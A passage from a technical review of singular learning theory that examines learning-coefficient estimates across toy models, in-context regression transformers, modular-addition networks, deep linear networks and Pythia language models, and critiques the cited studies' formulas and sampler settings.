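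In the toy model, every transition that Chen and colleagues observed in training lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ. After including the prior constants, they conclude that all but two of these transitions probably have antecedents. The evidence is inconclusive for the other two, which are between variants of the 4-gon. Their antecedents would occur at such small sample sizes that slight changes in λ or the constants could remove them.

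The order of the transitions provides another check. If training passes through several solutions in the same order as the posterior, each step must save less loss per unit of added λ than the one before. The observed sequences meet this condition. For example, the formula gives about 380 data points for the step from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon and about 1,590 for the step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon.

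This evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, but it comes from one small model in which solutions with lower loss mostly have higher λ anyway. A transition that lowered λ would be a harder case for the hypothesis. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports such a transition in a network that learned addition modulo 53. The estimated λ rose at first, then fell smoothly through the rest of training as the network went from memorising its examples to generalising.

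If λ and the loss both fall, the leading terms predict no switch. Differences in the constant terms could still produce one, but comparing coefficients would not be enough to find it.

Researchers now often use the theory without settling this question. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as its own small Bayesian model. Researchers can then study the network at that point with Bayesian tools, but this doesn't identify the solution that training will reach next.

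### Two known solutions in a transformer

Chen and colleagues could calculate λ because they could write down each solution's weights and count its free directions. For larger networks, researchers may know which functions compete without knowing any weights that compute them. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*.

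The experiments used transformers with 2.65 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example's label y is a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise. The eight weights, together called a task, stay the same within a sequence, and the transformer has to work them out from the earlier examples. Each sequence uses a task drawn from a fixed pool of M tasks. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further run used unlimited tasks.

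Two methods compete. Ridge regression, a standard form of least squares that favours small weights, ignores the pool and works on any task. The alternative is to memorise the pool and average its tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. For any finite M, memorising gives the lowest possible loss, but its advantage shrinks as M grows. Carroll and colleagues expected its λ to grow with M, because there are more tasks to store. This leads to three predictions:

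- **Small pools.** Memorising has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so training should go straight to it.
- **Intermediate pools.** Memorising has the lower loss but the higher λ, so training should approach ridge regression first and then leave it.
- **Large pools.** The difference in loss is tiny and the difference in λ is large, so training should still be at ridge regression when it ends.

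The transformers behaved roughly this way. With 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the transformers specialised. The turning point came later with more tasks, at about 2,600 training steps for 16 tasks, 3,200 for 32, 9,200 for 64 and 14,700 for 128. With 182 or 256 tasks, the transformers ended between ridge regression and the specialised solution, and with 362 or more they ended at ridge regression.

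The coefficients are less certain than in the toy model. Carroll and colleagues could calculate the loss of each ideal method directly, but estimating λ requires a network's weights, so they ran the sampling estimator on the fully trained transformers. As expected, the estimated λ for memorising rose with M, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the pool sizes where transformers began to approach ridge regression first. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks. They suggest that these transformers may not have fully memorised their pools.

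Carroll and colleagues did not calculate a crossover sample size, so this tests the order and direction of changes but not their timing. The outcome for large pools also differs from the Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian learner with enough data must switch to memorising, however small the advantage of doing so, but the transformers with 362 or more tasks showed no sign of switching in 150,000 steps. This might be due to limited capacity, too little training or a loss of the ability to change, or gradient descent might follow a different rule, and Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion.

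*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that learns to move towards a goal. At first the agent moves up or left at random. It then settles on one direction regardless of where the goal is, and finally moves to the goal's location. The estimated λ jumped at the transitions and was higher in later stages. Again, the estimates came from policies that training had already reached.

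In the transformer experiment, training never found the solution that memorises a pool of 362 or more tasks. Its exact function and loss are known, but Carroll and colleagues had no weights at which to measure its λ. They could measure λ for memorising only in the smaller pools, where training found that solution.

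## Measurements on small instances of modular addition

Modular addition is a more convenient test than in-context regression because training finds both competing solutions at small sizes. Researchers can therefore measure each solution's learning coefficient and see how it grows with the size of the problem.

The task is to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. With p = 53, for example, 48 + 10 gives 5. There are p² pairs (a, b), and the network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest.

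### Memorising and Fourier features

A network can memorise the training pairs one by one, which gives it no way to answer the others. Or it can place the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/p for some whole number k, called the frequency. Adding two angles then wraps around automatically, as the remainder does. For each candidate answer c, the network computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

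which is 1 when c is correct and smaller otherwise. One frequency separates the answers poorly, since with p = 53 and k = 1 a near miss still scores 0.993. When the network adds up several frequencies, the scores for wrong answers partly cancel and the right answer stands out. The part of the network that handles one frequency is called a circuit.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) works out these weights by hand for a two-layer network, choosing the phases so that the waves reinforce each other only at the correct answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the same kind of solution.

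Networks often memorise the training pairs first, fitting them perfectly while doing badly on the rest of the table. In what is called grokking, their test accuracy rises sharply only much later, sometimes after many times as many steps. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) attributes the delay to an early phase in which the network's features stay close to their random starting values and training mostly adjusts how the network combines them. The paper proves that such a network has a large error on the full table. It also shows that weights that generalise far better exist, and that gradient descent with a penalty on large weights can eventually find them.

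### The hackathon measurements

In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) ran the sampling estimator on both solutions during a hackathon that October. Their network turns each of the two input numbers into a short vector, applies a separate linear map to each vector, adds the results, passes the sum through a GELU (a smooth variant of the ReLU) and produces p output scores. They trained it for five values of the prime p, the largest being 53, and averaged the results of five independent training and sampling runs for each.

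To measure pure memorising, they trained the same kind of network on a random commutative operation, which is a table of random answers where swapping a and b gives the same answer. The table follows no other rule, so the network can only memorise it.

| Task | Predicted effective dimension | Measured | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 4p for one circuit | about 8p | primes up to 53 |
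| Random table | 0.8p², the number of training pairs | about 0.8p², plus a constant | p from 5 to 25 |

Panickssery and Vaintrob left the derivation of 4p to a later post, but a simple count gives the same number. A circuit needs two coordinates on the circle for each of the p inputs and two weights for each of the p outputs.

The comparison between the measured and predicted values is uncertain by a factor of two. The post writes the probability of a low loss as the permitted loss to the power d/2 and calls d the learning coefficient, so its d is twice the λ used here, and an effective dimension of 4p means λ = 2p. The standard estimator returns λ, not 2λ, and Panickssery and Vaintrob do not mention doubling its output. If they plotted that output directly, the measured value of 8p is four times the prediction for one circuit, not twice, and the value for the memorising networks is twice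 their prediction. If they did double it, the estimates are λ ≈ 4p and, for the memorising networks, λ ≈ 0.4p². The ratio between the estimates for the two solutions is the same either way.

They suggest that the estimate for modular addition is too high because the sampler stays among weights that implement at least two circuits. Every network they trained had learned at least four circuits. At p = 53, the number of circuits ranged from four to seven, yet the estimates were all within about 10% of each other.

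Their idealised loss explains the second observation better than the first. Let rᵢ be the distance from the current weights to those that would make circuit i perfect, and let c be the number of circuits. If one perfect circuit is enough, the loss behaves like r₁²r₂²…r_c². As with the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂², the volume of low-loss weights has the same exponent as for a single factor, so extra circuits don't increase it. If two perfect circuits are needed, the loss is a sum of products that each leave out one circuit. Each product is about ε when every rᵢ is about ε^(1/(2(c−1))), and the volume of such weights has an exponent c/(c − 1) times that for one circuit.

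That is double for two circuits, but only 1.33 times for four and 1.17 times for seven. So the need for a second circuit accounts for at most a third of the increase from 4p to 8p, and less if the gap is really a factor of four. Panickssery and Vaintrob expect the coefficient to be independent of the number of circuits only for a middle range of weight penalties. They expect each circuit to add to the coefficient under a strong penalty, when the circuits are small.

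The circuits may also differ in type. The code that accompanies the post, *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, sorts them into "clock" and "pizza" circuits according to whether frequency k reappears as k or as 2k just before the output. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the architectures previously thought to differ in this way share one class of representations. If so, it is more reasonable to speak of a single generalising solution with a single coefficient.

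### Carrying the two laws to p = 113

Taken at face value, the two laws cross where 8p = 0.8p², at p = 10. Memorising would be simpler below that, and the Fourier solution would be simpler by a factor of p/10 above it. The doubling question does not affect this, but the constant in the memorising law would move the crossing, as would a different training fraction. The smallest prime that Panickssery and Vaintrob list in both series is 23, so the crossing is an extrapolation.

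Grokking experiments often use p = 113, a little more than twice the largest prime measured. At p = 113, the laws give a learning coefficient of 904 for the Fourier solution and about 10,200 for memorising, or half of each if the plotted values were doubled.

The second figure can't be right for a network of the size they used. The example in their code has vectors of length 12 and 48 hidden units, so at p = 113 it would have at most about 8,000 parameters, and λ at a minimum of the loss can't exceed half the number of parameters. A network of that size could not store 10,200 arbitrary answers. The quadratic fit already gets worse above p = 25. Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute this to the network's size, which grows only in proportion to p while the table grows as p², and expect a larger network to restore the fit.

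Dividing the estimate by nβ gives the average excess loss of the sampled weights, which indicates how well they perform the task. At the standard temperature, with 80% of the table used for training, an estimate of 8p at p = 53 corresponds to an average excess loss of about 1.5. A network that guesses uniformly among 53 answers has a loss of 4.0, so the sampled weights were much worse than the trained network but better than uniform guessing.

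For the random table at p = 25, an estimate of 500 corresponds to an average excess loss of 6.2, while uniform guessing gives a loss of only 3.2. If the plotted value was doubled, the average is 3.1. In either case, the sampler's draws had on average lost everything the network had memorised. A sampler that has moved that far from the solution returns an estimate roughly proportional to n, the number of training pairs, regardless of the exponent at the solution. With uniform guessing, for example, the estimate would be n log p / log n, or about n/2. The quadratic law may therefore reflect the sampler more than the memorising solution, and its close match with theory is weaker evidence than it looks.

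Panickssery and Vaintrob give other reasons for caution. The theory assumes unlimited data, but modular addition has only p² examples. The number of possible answers is also large compared with the number of examples, and the task is unusually symmetric.

### Formulas for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues derive coefficients for a simpler network in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. It has K hidden units that square their input, with no biases. Each unit has 2p input weights, one for each possible value of a and b, and p output weights. Multiplying a unit's input weights by α and dividing its output weights by α² changes nothing, which leaves 3p − 1 directions that matter. If the units are otherwise independent and all the directions affect the loss quadratically, then

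λ = K(3p − 1)/2

This is their formula for the late stage of training, when the network has learned useful features.

They model the memorising stage by freezing the input weights at random values and training only the output weights. The model is then a linear regression, and λ is p/2 times the number of linearly independent features the hidden units provide. For widths well below p², they bound λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

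Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising solution with a lower learning coefficient. Their formulas seem to imply the opposite. At p = 53 and K = 1,024, the late-stage formula gives 80,896 for the generalising solution, nearly three times the larger of the two bounds for the memorising solution (2,782.5 and 27,136).

But the two formulas describe different models. The memorising formula counts only the output weights, because the input weights are frozen, while the late-stage formula counts both layers. Unfreezing the input weights at the memorising solution can add directions in which the loss curves but cannot remove any, so by the Hessian bound the memorising coefficient is at least as high in the full network as in the frozen one.

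The late-stage formula isn't specific to the Fourier solution either. It holds for any weights in general position, so it also gives 80,896 for a memorising network with both layers trained and every unit in use. Even that number is too high for this task. There are only p² inputs, each with p outputs, so the squared error is an average over p³ = 148,877 separate errors. Under the regularity conditions in the paper, λ is half the number of independent ways in which the outputs can change, so it can't exceed 74,438.5. The paper's own ceiling is about twice as high because it assumes that, for every pair of input weights, the outputs on some input depend on their product, even though no input contains two different values of a.

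As a remedy, Cullen and colleagues replace K with an effective width K_eff, the number of units whose output weights are not all zero, because the structured solution usually relies on only some of the units. The late-stage figure then falls below 27,136 once K_eff is 343 or less, about a third of the units. If the memorising solution's coefficient were at its lower bound of 2,782.5, K_eff would have to be 35 or less. But the upper bound is the relevant one here, because random squared features can span the whole p²-dimensional space of functions on the table, so 1,024 of them are almost certainly independent and the frozen coefficient is exactly 27,136.

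A fairer test is to freeze the first layer in both solutions. Suppose each unit in the Fourier network responds to a single frequency. Squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b gives a constant, a wave in a alone, a wave in b alone and a product of the two original waves. Over all 26 frequencies at p = 53, these terms span one constant, 52 functions of a, 52 functions of b and 104 products, or 209 functions in all. The network therefore has at most 209 linearly independent features at any width, and its learning coefficient with the first layer frozen is at most 53 × 209/2 = 5,538.5.

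| First layer, frozen (p = 53, K = 1,024) | Independent features | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,024 | 27,136 |
| Fourier, one frequency per unit | at most 209 | at most 5,538.5 |

On this comparison the generalising solution is simpler by a factor of nearly five, as Cullen and colleagues say. Neither the comparison nor the formulas in the paper settle whether it is also simpler in the full network, where the input weights contribute to both coefficients.

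The memorising theorem also assumes that the frozen features can fit the whole table, which takes about p² = 2,809 units with random features. At that width the frozen coefficient is 74,438.5, equal to the ceiling above, so no regular solution could be more complex. At K = 1,024 the frozen network cannot exactly fit even the 1,124 pairs in the paper's training set. The networks in the experiments could memorise those pairs only because training also changed the first layer's weights.

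### What the estimates did during training

Cullen and colleagues also ran the sampling estimator throughout training, using only the training pairs. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the estimated coefficient closely followed the loss on unseen pairs and fell as the network began to generalise. They saw similar curves for other values of p, width and learning rate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* also reported a fall in λ on this task.

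*Here's a quick interesting-seeming devinterp result* describes another run in which the estimate tracked the test loss through grokking. The post calls this encouraging but also surprising, because the theory concerns a Bayesian learner that receives more data, not a network trained for more steps on the same data.

The evidence from the hackathon is less clear. Panickssery and Vaintrob thought that their estimates showed the switch to generalising. In the comments on *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a reader pointed out that the test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but that the only change in the estimated coefficient was that it began to rise faster. The reader thought that the falling training loss could explain this. The estimate should also fall, not rise, if the network is moving to a simpler solution.

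A network partway through training is not at a minimum of the loss, so Panickssery and Vaintrob kept the sampler from drifting toward lower loss by blocking movement along the gradient measured at the start of sampling. They describe the resulting estimates as an ad hoc extension of the learning coefficient, with no exact theoretical value for comparison.

The later curves are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. When Cullen and colleagues changed the spring strength and step size on a single trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed and compared only trends. They used an nβ of 30, whereas the standard choice for 1,124 training pairs is about 160. At 30, a coefficient of 27,136 would require an average excess loss of about 900 per example, but a network that outputs only zeros has a squared error of 1. Such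 an estimate would depend little on the shape of the loss near the solution, so we can't determine from these experiments whether the memorising coefficient is 27,136.

### Does the coefficient grow with the network?

The two studies found different effects of width. Panickssery and Vaintrob compared three network sizes, the largest with more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, and the estimate rose slightly with size. Cullen and colleagues found that for a fixed p, the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width eventually generalised.

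| | Panickssery and Vaintrob | Cullen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | GELU | Squaring, without biases |
| Route from input to hidden layer | Through a short shared vector | Direct |
| Effect of p on the estimate | Linear, about 8p | Linear |
| Effect of network size | Slight, less than proportional | Proportional to width |

Several differences could explain this. The hackathon comparison covers a narrow range and has only one run per size, so it could miss a moderate trend. The short vector also limits how many independent circles the network can use, however many hidden units follow it. The two groups also set up the sampler differently, which alone can change an estimate greatly.

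Because the coefficient grows with width, Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network is not just a small solution with redundant units attached, which they expect would have the same coefficient at every width. That inference needs more support, because a redundant unit in a quadratic network can itself raise the coefficient. Without a bias, the unit has no equivalent of a ReLU unit's off state. If its output weights are zero, all p of them must stay near zero, which can add p/2 to the coefficient. If its input weights are zero instead, they must stay within about ε^(1/4) of zero, which can add about as much. The effective-width formula leaves out this increase.

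A construction shows how much it matters. For one frequency, combining a and b amounts to multiplying two complex numbers, which takes three ordinary multiplications. Two squaring units can supply one multiplication, because (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st. At p = 53 there are 26 frequencies, so 156 units are enough for all of them, and one more supplies the constant. These 157 units reproduce the whole table with zero squared error. Counting 79 for each unit in use and 26.5 for each spare unit gives an upper bound on λ at any larger width:

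| Width K | All units in use | 157 in use, spare units free | 157 in use, spare units counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20,224 | 12,403 | 15,027 |
| 512 | 40,448 | 12,403 | 21,811 |
| 1,024 | 74,439 (ceiling) | 12,403 | 35,379 |

The last column also rises in a straight line, so linear growth does not rule out a small solution with spare units. It rises more slowly than the first column and, if extended, would not reach zero at a width of zero. A strictly proportional rise therefore favours a network that uses all its units, but confirming this would require the absolute values of the estimates, which are unreliable.

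The memorising formula, pK/2, and the late-stage formula are both proportional to width and grow almost exactly in proportion to p. They differ mainly by a factor of three. Straight lines in the measurements are therefore consistent with either formula.

A bound from the smallest solution is also valid for a wider network if it includes the spare units' contribution. For the GELU network, the small solution gives a useful first guess over the sizes tested, with the measured value two to four times the guess. The guess assumes an idealised single circuit, whereas the trained networks contained at least four.

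For the quadratic network, the guess gets worse as the network gets wider. If training uses every unit, the trained network at K = 1,024 could have about twice the coefficient of the small solution with its spare units counted, and about six times the 12,403 we would get by assuming those units add nothing. Gradient descent at that width may therefore reach a more complex version of the solution than the one the bound describes.

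The size of the smallest solution depends on the architecture and on what counts as solving the task. The 157 units use every frequency because they have to match the table exactly. A network needs far fewer units if it only has to pick the right answer. Google PAIR, a research group, gave a small network the positions of the numbers on a circle and found that five hidden units reached perfect accuracy with 67 possible values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) predicts, and confirms in experiments, that the number of features needed grows only as the logarithm of p in networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer.

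These counts don't directly give λ. Even with few features, each of the p inputs and outputs must have its own position on every circle, so the number of constrained weights still grows at least in proportion to p. As with hand-built classifiers, weights that only produce the right answer are also not yet at a minimum of the cross-entropy loss.

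## Extrapolating from small networks and problems to large ones

To extrapolate λ to a size where training has not found a solution, we train networks at several smaller sizes, check that each has found the solution in question, and run the sampling estimator on each. We then fit a formula for λ as a function of size, such as a straight line or a power law, to these estimates and use it to calculate λ at the target size. "Size" can mean the width or depth of the network, or the difficulty of the task, such as the prime p in modular addition.

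Extrapolating from small networks and problems to large ones can fail because the estimator is biased, the formula is wrong, or the network reaches a different solution at the larger size.

A bias of the same percentage at every size only rescales the curve, but a bias that changes with size also changes the curve's shape. Suppose λ follows a power law, and the estimate is 5% too low at one size and 5% too high at ten times that size. Extending the power law fitted to these two estimates by another factor of 100 in size gives a value 28% too high.

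A change of solution is easy to miss if we look only at the estimated learning coefficients. In the in-context regression experiments, the transformers moved towards memorising their tasks when the pool of tasks was small and ended at ridge regression when it was large. A curve fitted to all the trained networks would have combined the coefficients of two different solutions.

### Low-rank maps and autoencoders

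Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, measured how the estimate grows with difficulty in three families of small models. One family has a known answer. Its networks have 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs, with no nonlinearity, so they compute linear maps of rank at most r. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank r has r(200 − r) degrees of freedom. Each has to match the target and contributes ½ to the coefficient, so

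λ = ½r(200 − r) = −0.5r² + 100r

Lakkapragada estimated λ at 20 values of r between 1 and 100 and fitted a quadratic, whose leading terms were −0.429r² + 87.342r. These terms give values 11% to 13% below the exact ones:

| Rank r | Exact λ | Fitted value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 | 830.5 | 119.5 (12.6%) |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4,444.2 | 555.8 (11.1%) |

Because the percentage error hardly changes, we could correct for it. If we knew the exact value at r = 10 and scaled the whole curve up to match, the estimate at r = 100 would be 5,084, which is less than 2% too high.

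The choice of formula matters much more here. The coefficient is 487.5 at r = 5 and 950 at r = 10. A straight line through these points gives 9,275 at r = 100, nearly twice the true value, even though neither measurement has any error.

Another family consists of autoencoders, networks that pass their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The inputs have 100 coordinates but vary in only r dimensions. The narrow layer has r units, with a ReLU layer of 128 units on each side. Lakkapragada found that the estimate grew linearly with r (R² = 0.998), but had no theory to explain it.

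The straight line is less surprising because a purely linear autoencoder also gives one. Such a network must send each of r independent directions to the right point in a 100-dimensional space. That imposes 100r conditions, and λ is half that number, 50r. But ReLU autoencoders may have a different slope, and their line could bend outside the measured range. Each extra unit in the narrow layer also adds 257 parameters, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more complex data from the effect of a larger network.

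### Why the polynomial estimates came out low

Polynomials, the remaining family, are the simplest, but their estimates are the hardest to extrapolate. Lakkapragada fitted 500 data points with polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000, using inputs from −1 to 1, −0.75 to 0.75, or −0.5 to 0.5. A polynomial of degree D has D + 1 coefficients, so λ should be (D + 1)/2 if the model is regular. The estimates were lower than this for all three intervals, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates.

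Two polynomials of degree at most D with different coefficients can't agree everywhere on an interval, however short, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most D and so has at most D zeros. Lakkapragada is therefore wrong to suggest that the limited range of inputs creates singularities because two different polynomials could agree on a short interval. The model is regular, and λ is exactly (D + 1)/2.

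A more likely cause is that some directions are nearly flat, and the sampler cannot distinguish them from exactly flat ones. Between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰ never exceeds 0.001, so changing its coefficient by 1 raises the mean squared error by only about 0.00000005. The loss does curve upward in this direction, but the coefficient would have to change by several hundred for the curvature to have a measurable effect on the sampler. The penalty that keeps the sampler near its starting point prevents it from moving that far.

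We can work out how much this matters. If the loss rises as gδ² when a coefficient changes by δ, that direction contributes on average

nβg / (2nβg + γ)

to the estimate, where γ is the strength of the spring. The contribution is close to ½ when 2nβg is much larger than γ, and close to zero when it is much smaller. Lakkapragada used γ = 1, and for 500 data points the standard nβ is about 80. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the constant term contributes 0.50, x contributes 0.47, x² contributes 0.33, x³ contributes 0.13, and x⁴ contributes 0.03. The higher powers together add less than 0.01, and the overlap between powers can only lower the total. With these settings, then, even a perfect sampler would return less than 1.5 at any degree, while the true coefficient at degree 1,000 is 500.5.

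The size of the dataset also limits the estimate. With 500 data points, the polynomial has more coefficients than points above degree 499, so some changes to the coefficients have no effect on the training loss. The estimator uses the training loss, so it can't return more than 250, even with a perfect sampler. But λ, which depends on the loss over the whole distribution, keeps rising with the degree.

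The bias in this family therefore grows with size, and a curve fitted to the estimates would reflect the sampler's settings more than λ.

### Exact coefficients of deep linear networks

For deep linear networks, a theorem replaces the guess about the formula. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the lowest λ among all the weights that compute a given linear map, for layers of any width. When the network has N weight matrices, every layer has width H and the map has rank r, the formula reduces to

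λ = r(2H − r)/2 + (N + 1)(H − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N)

where a is the remainder after dividing H − r by N. The first term comes from the r dimensions that the network has to transmit correctly. The other two come from the H − r dimensions that it has to block. A deeper network has more places to block a signal, which gives the weights more freedom, so λ falls with depth.

For a map of rank 10 and layers of width 100, the formula gives:

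| Weight matrices N | Half the parameter count | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 3,380 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 3,177.5 |
| 90 | 450,000 | 2,997.5 |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,997.5 |

Once N reaches H − r (90 here), λ stops falling. Lau and colleagues evaluated the general formula for many random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found the same downward trend, although the deeper networks had more parameters.

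A straight line through the first two rows predicts a negative λ at six matrices. A curve of the form A + B/N through the same two points gives exactly the right value at 90 matrices, 2,997.5, and is less than 1% too low at 1,000. Two shallow networks are therefore enough to predict λ for a very deep one, but only if we already know the form of the curve.

Even a formula that fits perfectly at small sizes can fail beyond them. Consider a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of H units and 100 outputs that learns the zero map. For even widths up to 200, Aoyagi's theorem gives

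λ = 50H − H²/8

so any three of these widths are enough to find the parabola exactly. Above 200 units, λ stays at 5,000. The parabola would give zero at a width of 400.

The old formula stops applying once the width H passes 200 because the simplest solution changes. Up to that width, the first matrix in the solution has rank H/2, and the second matrix sends all of the first matrix's outputs to zero. The first matrix has only 100 inputs, so its rank can't exceed 100 and can no longer grow with the width once H passes 200.

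We also can't assume that the same form holds in other architectures. For a fixed depth and rank, λ grows roughly as the square of the width in a deep linear network with equal widths, but only as the square root of the width in the one-input tanh network that learns the zero function.

### Accuracy where the coefficient is known

Deep linear networks also provide most of the evidence on the accuracy of the sampling estimator. Lau and colleagues matched the theoretical values up to 100 million parameters only after they had tuned the sampler separately for each range of sizes:

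| Parameters (approximate) | Step size | Sampling steps | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 to 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the step size is too small, the sampler does not spread out fully before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If the step size is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run fail. Larger networks need smaller steps, and therefore longer runs. Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the average loss is completely flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is far too low. They discarded the first 90% of each run.

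These checks do not require the true λ, so researchers can also apply them to nonlinear networks, but passing them doesn't prove that an estimate is right. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared the standard sampler with a slower one that uses the full dataset at every step. In a ReLU network with 850 parameters, the two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. This suggests that small batches add little error, though both samplers could still misestimate λ in the same way. Furman and Lau say that the estimator's accuracy in nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians derive exact coefficients for more networks.

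One of Furman and Lau's own experiments shows how the estimate can change when λ does not. They trained deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs from very small starting weights. Such a network learns in stages, in which the loss stays level and then drops as the network moves to a map of higher rank. They found that the estimated coefficient rose each time the loss dropped. At every point they generated the labels from the current network, so its weights were always a global minimum.

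Aoyagi's formula, however, gives 12.5 for every rank from zero to five if the hidden layers have more than ten units, so in networks of that width the jumps could not have come from the lowest λ for each map. Each run of the sampler lasted only 100 steps. When the weights are close to zero, moving them a short distance barely changes the output, so a short run can miss constraints that would appear at a finer scale or over a longer run. The estimate tracked a real change in the network's effective rank, not a change in the exponent.

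Hitchcock and Hoogland varied the step size for five samplers, using 100 deep linear networks in each experiment. Every sampler's average error was close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the standard sampler's runs failed at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

The RMSProp and Adam versions fail differently when the step size is too large. The RMSProp version returns values orders of magnitude above half the parameter count, which are easy to spot because the true λ can't be that large. The Adam version gets worse gradually, and its loss curve shows no obvious sign of the problem. The RMSProp version is therefore easier to tune in a language model, where nobody knows λ.

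The best sampler may depend on the size of the network. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, two samplers that use momentum did best overall. From one million to 100 million parameters, the adaptive samplers did better, at least at the most degenerate solutions. Someone fitting a curve across this range would have to either use a poor sampler at one end or switch samplers partway, and switching could create a jump in the estimates unrelated to λ.

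Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the adaptive samplers ranked networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. If too small a step size lowers all the estimates by a similar percentage, their ranking stays the same, as it would with the shortfall in Lakkapragada's low-rank maps.

No theorem gives the expected size of the errors. The loss of a network with N matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for two or more matrices its slope grows faster than the distance from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that existing convergence proofs assume the slope does not grow this fast, and they cite results in which basic samplers diverge because it does.

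Measured errors are fairly modest in most cases where researchers know λ and have tuned the sampler well. The error can be much larger when the loss has many nearly flat directions, as with the polynomials, and language models may well have many such directions.

### Language models of different sizes

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of sizes. It estimates λ for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Nobody knows the true coefficients, so the paper compares the estimates with how far each model could be compressed.

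The compression method, quantization, rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. A solution with a larger λ occupies a smaller region of low loss, so it should need a finer grid to stay inside that region. By comparing the volume of a grid cell with the volume law, Urdshals and colleagues get a rough formula for the number of bits per weight:

b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted rise in loss. They then took checkpoints from each model's training and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within each model, the number of grid intervals rose almost in a straight line with the estimated λ over a wide range of checkpoints. The linear fits, which leave out some checkpoints, have R² values of at least 0.98.

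This is encouraging, but it supports the estimates less strongly than one might think from the R². Both quantities generally rise during training, so they would be correlated even if they were only loosely related. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the grid size against the training step gives similar curves. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of grid intervals (the number of bits), not for the number of intervals itself.

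The permitted rise in loss is also too large for the formula to apply directly. Since λ is at most d/2, a permitted rise of 0.5 gives at most half a bit per weight, but distinguishing even two values takes one bit. The constants that the formula omits must therefore account for much of the precision the models need.

Other forms of compression gave less regular results. Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, and models with a higher estimated λ mostly tolerated less of this compression. In the largest model, however, the amount tolerated stopped changing late in training while the estimate kept rising.

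Urdshals and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model and did not fit a law for how λ grows with model size. Their sampler settings would make such a law hard to interpret. The step size fell from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and models with at least a billion parameters were sampled for 100 steps per run instead of 200. The spring that pulls the sampler back toward its starting weights had a strength of 300 in every model.

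We can estimate how far the sampler gets along a flat direction with these settings. Over T steps of size s, the variance of a weight reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−γsT) of the maximum that the spring allows:

| Model | Step size | Steps | Share of the maximum variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 10⁻³ | 200 | nearly 100% |
| Pythia-410M | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | nearly 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 59% |
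| Pythia-2.8B | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9% |

This calculation ignores the adaptive scaling of the steps, which changes the numbers for each weight. Still, the sampler probably explores a much smaller part of the surroundings in the largest models, which could lower their estimates relative to those of the smaller models. A curve fitted across the family would mix this effect with any real change in λ. Longer runs would help, but a single estimate for the largest model already took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU.

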